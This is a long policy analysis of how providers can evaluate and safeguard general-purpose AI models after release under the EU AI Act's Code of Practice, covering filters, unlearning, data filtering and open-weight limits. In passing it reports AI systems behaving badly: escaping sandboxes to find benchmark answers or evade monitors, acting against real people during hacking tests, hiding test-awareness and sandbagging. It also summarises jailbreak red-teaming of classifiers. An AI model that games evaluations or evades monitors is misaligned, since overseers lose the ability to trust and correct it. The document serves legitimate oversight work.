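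CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, by running the published weights on cloud processors. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks, in five fields from cybersecurity to mathematics, and committed itself to them before it knew the results. It combined the scores with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. The probability p that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

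p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's published scale, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, and every 200 extra points of ability triple the odds. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should solve about three in four of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with US models about two months old, but CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI has never published, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The difference could be because V4's training data included test questions or because DeepSeek chose favourable benchmarks. CAISI did not establish which. Either way, a provider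 that tests late should include tasks that its model can't have seen.

The second evaluation tested hacking ability. The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The testers used 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and asked the model to turn each into a working attack. They also gave it ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

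| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser flaws | 32% | 24% | – |
| Flaws with which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers ran only some of their usual evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so one complete attack there does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

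Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment came a week after the hosted launch but before the weights were published, a step that nobody can reverse. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, deliberately used such an interval for its next model, GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. A provider that has released only a hosted model can still evaluate it before deciding whether to publish the weights.

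Neither evaluation would satisfy the Code on its own. CAISI mostly measured DeepSeek V4's general ability, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered one of the four risks.

### What the provider loses by testing late

If Birch's provider saved no versions during training, it can't find out when Birch acquired a dangerous capability. If it replaced the original version with a better one in January 2026 and deleted the old weights, nobody can now test the version that people used for the first three months. Outside researchers lose access to a hosted version earlier, when the provider stops offering it.

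Old test questions also become less useful. Many benchmarks are online with their answers, and developers train on text from the web, so a model may score well because the answers were in its training data. A provider that still has that data can search it for the questions. One that has lost the data can use questions written after training ended, as long as the model has no online access to the answers during the test.

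New questions make it harder to compare results over time. When CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship, it used a larger set of questions than in its earlier tests of DeepSeek models and warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable.

The results also come too late to stop the release, and UK AISI points out that open-weight models can't be withdrawn afterward. Others can still use the results as a warning. For example, UK AISI concluded from tests of open-weight models that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced hacking capabilities become available without the same safeguards (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026).

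### What the provider gains

Developers can evaluate a released model with methods developed after its release. For example, OpenAI ran a newer set of tests on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and o3 and added the results to the models' existing safety reports. The tests measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

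Knowing how people use the model also improves the tests. If many of Birch's customers have connected the model to software that controls their computers, the evaluation should include that software.

More people can also test a model after release. CAISI needed no special access from DeepSeek, and it checked its own set-up by reproducing the company's published GPQA score. Outsiders can test hosted models through ordinary customer accounts, though with the safeguards on, and release may be their first opportunity to do so. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had done so. The Code leaves the choice of evaluator to the provider, so this is not in itself a breach.

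### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation predicts a model's behaviour in use only if the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test. The Code treats it as deception if a model detects an evaluation and deliberately performs worse, and Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise that risk. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, also links the problem to the Code's requirements for scientific rigour and for a safety margin when deciding whether risks are acceptable.

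In a test described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. The figure does not measure how often this suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to measure that by examining activity inside the model. The readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous. This is a good objection, because a provider that doesn't know the size or direction of the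 effect can't correct its results and can only leave a wider safety margin.

Evaluators often look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but this check is becoming weaker. According to 凤凰网科技's report on UK AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind these results, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

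By testing after release, Birch's provider can check whether Birch behaves the same way in tests as in logged conversations, or turn real tasks into tests, though this does not solve the problem. The comparison works best for common behaviour, because the most dangerous situations rarely occur in the logs.

Evaluators can also measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for sabotage of safety research by four models in simulations of work as a research assistant at an AI company. They also examined whether the models could distinguish the simulations from real use. A provider could report this measurement with its other results so that the AI Office can judge how far to trust them.

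### Monitoring and outside access after release

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires the provider to gather information about the model's abilities, behaviour and effects, including in its own products, from release until it stops offering the model. Samwald and colleagues suggest user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, logging that protects users' privacy, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Birch's provider can start all of this on the day Article 55 begins to apply, but it can't recover conversations from the previous six months that it never logged or has since deleted.

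The provider must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
- that version's chain of thought, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards

These evaluators study the model while it is in use. They are in addition to the evaluators who test it for the provider's own risk assessment under Appendix 3.5. The provider must publish its criteria for selecting them. It may not train on their tests without permission, and it may not take legal action against those who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. A late provider can offer all of this as soon as it has chosen the evaluators. Publishing an open-weight model's weights can itself provide the access, but the provider can't log how people use copies on their own machines.

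### Who counts as a qualified evaluator?

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On 15 July 2026, it presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators need testing skills and knowledge of the particular risk, and the provider must have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them. The experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October but may still change its views, so a provider that hires evaluators now can't be sure how the Office will score them.

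Qualified evaluators may also be unavailable when a provider needs them. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October.

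The AI Office's next workshop, in January 2027, is about embedded evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as evaluations in which independent experts work inside a company for an extended period, with access to its models, systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. The Office asks whether the experts should also see training data, internal usage logs and incident records, and what they should be free to publish.

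Embedded evaluation could suit a provider that starts late, because the evaluator could search old test results and interview the people who trained the model to recover some of the history that a new test can't supply. The Code does not currently require embedded evaluations, but it does require state-of-the-art methods, and the Office is asking experts which methods qualify in this field. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92.

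### Older models as safe reference models

A safe reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment. Appendix 2 of the Code exempts a model released before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 if the signatory has enough information about it and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Alder's March 2025 version could therefore serve as a reference, although nobody has assessed it under the Code. The improved January 2026 version came too late, because the Code compares individual versions. Birch, released in October 2025, would need a full assessment first.

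Suppose Alder's provider releases a smaller systemic-risk model in March 2027. The provider can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if three conditions hold. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than Alder on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk. There must be no known difference between the two that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The provider then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk and doesn't have to give independent researchers the access described in Measure 3.5.

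There is a reasonable case for this rule. Many people had used and studied these older models by July 2025, so any serious danger might already have become apparent. Qualified evaluators are scarce and do more good by testing the most capable new models. The rule also becomes less useful to providers each year, because new flagship models will usually outperform anything from before July 2025.

The case against this rule is that it favours providers that tested least, because a provider that has never looked for a danger has few grounds to believe in one. It also gives providers a reason not to test an older model before they have to. Years of use are weak evidence about rare, severe harms such as biological attacks. Better tools or elicitation can also reveal abilities in an old model that nobody noticed in 2025, and comparing benchmark scores would leave those abilities unexamined in the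 new model too.

The second case is stronger for models whose providers have not yet evaluated them. The rule does not exempt Alder itself, so its provider must still evaluate it by August 2027. If an evaluation in July 2027 finds that Alder gives substantial help with making a biological weapon, Alder no longer counts as a reference for that risk. Under the Code's six-month limit, the provider could then take until January 2028 to complete the smaller model's assessment, ten months after that model was released.

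## Which safeguards can be added later, and which had to be built in during training?

A provider that hosts its own model can still add most kinds of safeguard after release to meet its duty to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b). It can screen conversations, check who its users are and train the model to refuse more requests, but it would have to repeat pre-training to change what the model learned at that stage. Because the Article doesn't prescribe any technique, a later safeguard can make up for one left out during training if the remaining risk is acceptable.

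Measure 5.1 of the Code gives examples of safeguards. The table orders the main ones from easiest to hardest to add to a hosted model. It also includes system instructions, unlearning and architecture, which are not among the Measure's examples.

| Safeguard | What the provider must do after release | What the safeguard leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Edit a text | Everything the model knows and tends to do |
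| Account checks and staged access | Verify users and limit what each group can do | The full ability, for users who pass the checks |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Train separate models and install them on its servers | The ability, for anyone who gets past the filters |
| Training to refuse | Fine-tune the model and evaluate it again | Most of the knowledge behind the refusals |
| Unlearning | Fine-tune or edit the weights and check what remains | Often some of the knowledge, in hidden form |
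| Cleaner data in later training stages | Return to a saved earlier version and repeat those stages | Whatever the model learned in pre-training |
| Cleaner pre-training data | Repeat the pre-training run | Whatever the filter missed |
| A different architecture | Usually repeat the pre-training run | Risks that don't depend on the design |

The Code also mentions tools that help other companies reduce risks, ways to identify AI agents, and quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. A provider can offer the first two at any time, but they help only if other companies adopt them. Strong guarantees are still a research goal for large language models.

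### Filters on inputs and outputs

Anthropic has published detailed tests of filters it added to finished models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden content. For example, the rules permitted explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model to generate harmful and harmless conversations from these rules, then trained two classifiers on the conversations. One checks the user's request, and the other rates the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

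None of this changes the protected model's weights. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company used a prototype to guard a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited people to break it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single technique that produced all ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

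Anthropic then tested an improved version on 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. The filters reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial in February 2025, no participant got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not change the filters during the trial, whereas a provider in normal operation could retrain them when it noticed a successful attack.

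A good filter can work poorly if it is installed in a hurry. During the prototype test, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. A provider that adds filters late should therefore test the complete system on its own servers.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computation the filters need. They first replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, so that the larger one examined only suspicious conversations. In the final version, a "probe" does the first check using numbers the protected model already computes as it writes. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier.

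| System | Computation (first system = 100) | Serious flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole conversation | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious flaw here if it got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

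The saving is better established than the improvement in security. If the final system had been as easy to break as the first, there would still have been about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one flaw in 198,000 attempts. Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours. But experts working outside the reward programme did find some for the version with a small and a large filter, using automated tools and substantial effort.

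These tests also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which together make up one of the Code's four specified risks. A filter against hacking would probably be harder to build, because a security engineer and a criminal may make the same request. Harmful manipulation may be even harder to filter, since each message in a campaign can look innocent.

### Account checks and system instructions

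With staged access, a provider normally starts with a few vetted customers and admits more if monitoring reveals no serious problem. After release, the provider has to start from open access and restrict it. Birch's provider, for example, could leave ordinary use open to everyone but require proof of a research post for advanced virology. The checks take staff time and will drive some customers away.

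Vetted users keep access to the model's full ability, so the provider also has to protect their accounts. In an assessment of its safeguards, Anthropic lists exploiting exemptions for trusted users as one way an attacker might get sustained help with weapons, although it considers this unlikely.

System instructions are text given to the model before a conversation begins. A provider can change them in minutes at almost no cost, for example to make Birch ask for confirmation before it deletes files. The Code requires signatories to include these instructions in the Model Report. They are a weak defence against misuse, because a model can fail to follow them and because companies that use a model through an API often write their own.

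### Further training and unlearning

A provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. This takes far less computation than pre-training. But the model may start to refuse harmless requests too, and the provider has to evaluate the new version before releasing it.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of attack prompts when it relied on refusal training without filters. The prompts included many of the most effective known attacks, so the model would presumably have refused a larger share of ordinary dangerous requests.

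*Deep Ignorance*, an article by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes refusal training and input filters as ways of suppressing knowledge, and argues that they can plausibly work only if users reach the model solely through interfaces the developer monitors. The provider of a hosted model meets that condition but loses the protection if someone steals the weights.

Unlearning is meant to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches. A provider can train the model to become worse at predicting dangerous text, which is the reverse of normal training, or it can find the parts of the model that hold the knowledge and alter them.

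After unlearning, a model may stop answering questions about a virus, for example, but it is hard to tell whether it has lost the facts or only stopped producing them. Researchers can test this by trying to bring the knowledge back. If it returns with little effort, it was still in the weights.

The results so far are poor. Chen and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which people could still extract supposedly unlearned knowledge or unlearning damaged useful abilities. *Deep Ignorance*, the research paper behind EleutherAI's article of the same name, reports that safeguards added after pre-training have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. A full training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

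This weakness matters less for a hosted model, because users can't retrain it unless the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, which the provider can screen or close. Imperfect unlearning then still adds some protection, since an attacker has to get past the filters and recover the knowledge through conversation alone. But the provider should not tell the AI Office that the knowledge is gone just because the model has stopped answering questions about it.

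### Training data and architecture

Filtering pre-training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. Chen and colleagues tested this by training pairs of models from scratch. A classifier scored every document for dangerous content about weapons. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered data, and the other learned from the same number of documents, all scoring below a chosen threshold.

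At the best setting, filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed only about a third of the 8.7 points that the model had scored above chance. General knowledge, science, coding and prose did not get significantly worse. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of these weapons to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about the most capable models.

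The experiment also showed that a provider could easily choose the wrong filter. A large model with written instructions sorted test documents best, but adding it as a second check on the real training data slightly increased the trained model's dangerous knowledge. The researchers learned this only by training models on the filtered data. A provider that discovers such a mistake after its main training run can't correct it without another one.

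Newer ways of filtering training data may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that filtering became more effective as training compute increased. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model did about as well on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

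Some providers may have filtered their data for their own reasons before Article 55 applied to them. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the pre-training data of an open-weight model. A provider that starts late should check whether its engineers did something similar, because its Model Report must describe all the safeguards the provider has implemented.

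Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro shows what a provider can still do after pre-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the company did not start from scratch. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. It removed the security material and tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

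Moonshot then measured the effect of the removal with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

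The removal therefore prevented about a sixth of the increase. The released model is still much better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because general coding skill also helps with hacking. Moonshot aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Under the Code, a comparison with the frontier is not enough, because a signatory must show that the risk from its own model is acceptable.

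Birch's provider could do the same if it had saved a version from before the harmful material entered training. It could return to that version, clean the later data and repeat the remaining stages. The result would probably still count as Birch on the Commission's reading, because the pre-training run would be the same. This would not be possible if the provider had not saved such a version, or if Birch had learned the material in pre-training.

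Architecture is usually the hardest thing to change. It determines how much reasoning a model can do internally before it has to write something down. If Birch can do dangerous planning without writing any of it down, its provider can't simply add readable reasoning later. A probe on the model's internal activity might recover some of the missing information, but the published probes are designed to detect weapons content, not hidden plans.

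### Restricting or withdrawing the model

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to offer a model only while its risks are acceptable. A signatory that needs three months to repair a dangerous model must therefore restrict or suspend it in the meantime. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

Suppose Birch's provider finds on 15 June 2026 that Birch gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. That day, the provider could limit biology questions to vetted customers, if it can reliably tell those questions from others, or suspend Birch altogether. It could then install a filter, try to bypass it, and reassess the risk before reopening access. It could add refusal training and unlearning in the next version.

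The provider can also switch off internet access, connected tools or fine-tuning, depending on which of these creates the risk. The Code also mentions licence terms and usage restrictions, which are easy to add, but a contractual ban will not stop someone already planning a crime.

If restrictions are not enough, the provider can withdraw a hosted model by shutting off access. The provider then loses the income, and its customers lose products that depend on the model. Withdrawal can't take back instructions that someone already obtained, or remove abilities that other models gained by training on Birch's answers. If a customer runs a copy on its own machines, the provider needs that customer's cooperation to recall it.

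### Can a later safeguard replace a missed training choice?

Article 55(1)(b) covers systemic risks "including their sources". The Code's list of sources includes the model's access to tools, the amount of human oversight, the way the provider distributes the model and how easily people can remove its safeguards, and the provider of a hosted model can change all of these after release. This weakens the argument that the article requires the provider to deal with a risk where it began, such as in the training data.

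The rest of the Code also supports substitution. Measure 5.1 lists examples but makes none compulsory. In a recital on innovation, Samwald and colleagues write that if providers can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient alternatives, other companies should consider adopting them. So if Birch's provider never filtered its pre-training data, that alone does not put it in breach of Article 55(1)(b) today.

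For a hosted model, the published experiments suggest that a good filter added after training may more than make up for not having filtered the pre-training data. Anthropic's first filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, while filtering the pre-training data removed about a third of the measured knowledge. The two figures measure different things, and a provider that can use both methods should consider doing so. But the results give little evidence that only a change in training can make a hosted model safe.

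The provider can't simply choose the cheapest substitute. Under the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced one conclusively rules out the risk. Measures must also be proportionate. In early 2025, a provider might have argued that a filter requiring 24% more computation was disproportionate for a moderate risk. It can hardly argue that about a newer filter that requires about 1% more, although it would still have to pay for development and testing.

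### How robust must the replacement be?

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the provider distributes the model. It lists jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning as examples of such pressure. No current safeguard is unbreakable, and the word "sufficiently" allows for that. Measure 4.1 also requires the provider to add a safety margin in case someone circumvents, disables or subverts its safeguards.

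Even if few attacks get past a filter, the filter is not enough on its own, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attack had an independent 4.4% chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since many fail for the same reason, so this calculation is only an illustration. Account checks help because a provider that notices 50 blocked requests from one customer can investigate before the customer finds one that works.

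Whether a filter is enough also depends on how much help an attacker needs. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because they expect a non-expert to need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon. A filter that lets through an occasional answer may still prevent that. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance. If a single answer could cause great harm, a filter with the same success rate might not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

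Attackers may also get worse answers from a model when they bypass its safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues found that a model's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. A provider can count this in its favour, but only cautiously, because the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's performance less.

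Birch's provider would therefore need evidence about its own filter and model. It can't rely on Anthropic's numbers if it uses a different classifier, covers a different risk or lets customers fine-tune the model.

### Risks from the model's own tendencies

The filters described so far protect against people who misuse a model. But loss of control, another of the Code's four risks, can arise from the model's own tendencies. The Code's examples of harmful ones include a model seeking power, ignoring legal duties, resisting changes to its goals and colluding with other models.

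A filter that looks for forbidden subjects may miss such behaviour, because the individual steps can look like normal work. An AI agent might use ordinary commands to log in with a password it found or to turn off a log. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to find a benchmark's answers online, which a filter for weapons content would not have detected.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could adapt their classifiers to misaligned behaviour, but they didn't test this in their experiments. In UK AISI tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from sandboxes without alerting a monitor. A provider therefore has to consider that the model, as well as the user, may work around a safeguard.

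Fine-tuning can reduce a harmful tendency, but it can also make that tendency harder to detect. If the provider trains Birch on examples of deception it has caught, Birch may learn to avoid deception, or to avoid only the kinds the provider can detect. The Model Report must describe the limitations of each safeguard, and the Code's example of a limitation is that training on undesirable behaviour can make future cases harder to identify.

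Limiting what the model can do is a better substitute here. The provider can deny an agent access to passwords, run it in a closed environment and require a person to approve irreversible actions. These limits don't depend on the provider recognising the model's intentions. But they make the agent slower and less useful, and they can fail if the environment has a flaw or the person approves requests without reading them.

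These limits are also harder to enforce when customers connect a model to their own software through an API. Birch's provider controls the weights and sees the requests, but it may not know what a customer's program will do with the model's answers. The provider could restrict agent use to approved customers or to its own closed environment.

It is unclear whether better training data would have prevented these tendencies. Chen and colleagues propose removing texts that encourage deception or explain how an AI could carry it out, but only as future work. A provider that did not filter its data before training the model has missed the chance to do so, but nobody has yet shown that such filtering prevents harmful tendencies.

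### When only retraining or withdrawal remains

A provider runs out of substitutes when no combination of safeguards makes the remaining risk acceptable. This is most likely in the following situations:

- A small amount of help could cause severe harm, and the filters still let some of it through.
- The provider can't distinguish dangerous use from legitimate use, even with account checks.
- The model can evade monitoring, and customers need to give it the access that makes this dangerous.
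- Customers run copies on their own machines and won't install the safeguards.

In any of these cases, the provider should withdraw the model before retraining it, because retraining may take months and people would remain exposed to the risk in the meantime. In the last case, the provider also has to recover or disable the customers' copies. The Guidelines give providers of older models relief from retraining, but that relief probably doesn't cover Article 55, and even if it did, it wouldn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable.

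If the harmful ability came from a late training stage and the provider still has an earlier version, the provider can repeat that stage and assess the result before offering the model again. If the problem lies in the pre-training data or the architecture, the provider needs a new pre-training run. The Commission considers the result of that run a different model, so the provider would have to meet the duties for it from the day of release, and could filter the data and save intermediate versions from the start of the run.

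The provider of a hosted model can thus fully meet the duty to mitigate once its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, whatever it left out during training. If no safeguard is good enough, withdrawing the model ends the risk from further use of the copies the provider controls. The provider can meet the duty only in part if a serious risk remains outside its control, for example because someone has stolen the weights or a customer refuses to give up a copy.

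## What can a provider still do once the model's weights are public?

After publishing a model's weights, a provider can still stop offering them, change the licence for new users, publish safer versions and warn the companies that build on the model. None of these steps changes or retrieves the copies people have already downloaded. The provider can therefore fully meet the duty to mitigate systemic risks only if the risks stay acceptable after others have removed the model's safeguards, and otherwise can meet it only in part.

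### Why public weights change the answer

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. Users were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Many of those were probably repeat downloads, but OpenAI cannot restore an earlier version on any of the downloaded copies.

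The filters and account checks that protect a hosted model run on the provider's servers, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave them out. The provider can publish a filter with the weights, which helps companies that want one, but anyone else can easily disable it. Likewise, an updated, safer model protects only the people who install it.

A model's refusals are trained into its weights, so every copy has them, but users can train them away. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A company can also weaken the safeguards by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data.

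### How far open-weight models are behind

These limits matter more because the leading open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. By that measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

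*How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, but by 8 to 10 months on benchmarks whose questions are private. Public benchmark scores may overstate open-weight models' abilities, so the true gap could be wider than 93 days. Even so, abilities that closed providers restrict with filters today may be available without filters within a year.

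Some of these abilities are already dangerous. When developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser.

### The steps that remain

| Step | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
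|---|---|---|
| Stop offering the weights | People who would have downloaded them from the provider | Everyone who has a copy or can get one elsewhere |
| Change the licence | Later users who obey it | Earlier users and criminals |
| Ask hosting sites to remove copies | Casual users and companies that rent access | People with private copies |
| Publish a safer version or a filter | Users who install it | Users who prefer the old version |
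| Warn downstream companies | Companies the provider can identify | Unknown users |
| Watch public use | Nobody directly, but it informs the other steps | Private use |

The Code lists both withdrawal and recall as possible measures for a model with unacceptable risks. Under the Act's definitions, which cover AI systems, withdrawal aims to stop further supply, while recall aims to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it. A provider can withdraw an open-weight model from its own website in minutes, but a recall works only if everyone who holds a copy deletes it. Casper and colleagues note that ending the supply can make a model much less accessible, although nobody can reliably prevent people from using and sharing existing copies.

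A new licence has similar limits. Many developers publish weights under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that grants irrevocable rights, so people who have already downloaded the model may keep using and sharing it under those terms even if the provider later sets stricter ones. A stricter licence can still influence companies with legal departments, especially if it comes with a safer version they have reason to prefer. Abandoning open-source terms also wouldn't lose the provider a documentation exemption, because the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk.

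Requests to hosting companies may achieve more for very large models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), so at one byte per parameter a copy takes up about 3 terabytes. Few people own machines that can run it, so most users will probably rent access from a company that does. If the main hosting companies agreed to install filters, the filters would cover much of the ordinary use. A well-funded criminal group could still rent processors and run its own copy. gpt-oss-120b is about 25 times smaller, so far more people can run it privately.

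Sites that distribute weights are harder to police. Hugging Face hosts so many models that it struggles to find and remove those that break its rules, and a modified copy may appear under a different name. Researchers have developed tests that compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one model descends from the other. A provider could use these tests to search for versions of its model with the safeguards removed, then report those versions to the site. It could also identify copies by a mark hidden in the weights, but only if it added the mark before publishing them.

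The provider can warn downstream companies by updating the documentation that Article 53(1)(b) already requires it to give them. But anyone can download public weights anonymously, so the provider may not know which companies use the model. It can publish the warning where it distributes the weights and contact the companies it knows of. Companies that receive the warning can then add filters or switch models, which protects their customers but does not affect deliberate misuse elsewhere.

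The provider can still monitor public forums and shared modifications, but not private copies. The Code also suggests collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. This information comes too late to prevent the first breach, but it can help the provider decide what to change in the next version and whether to publish that version's weights.

### Which safeguards survive retraining?

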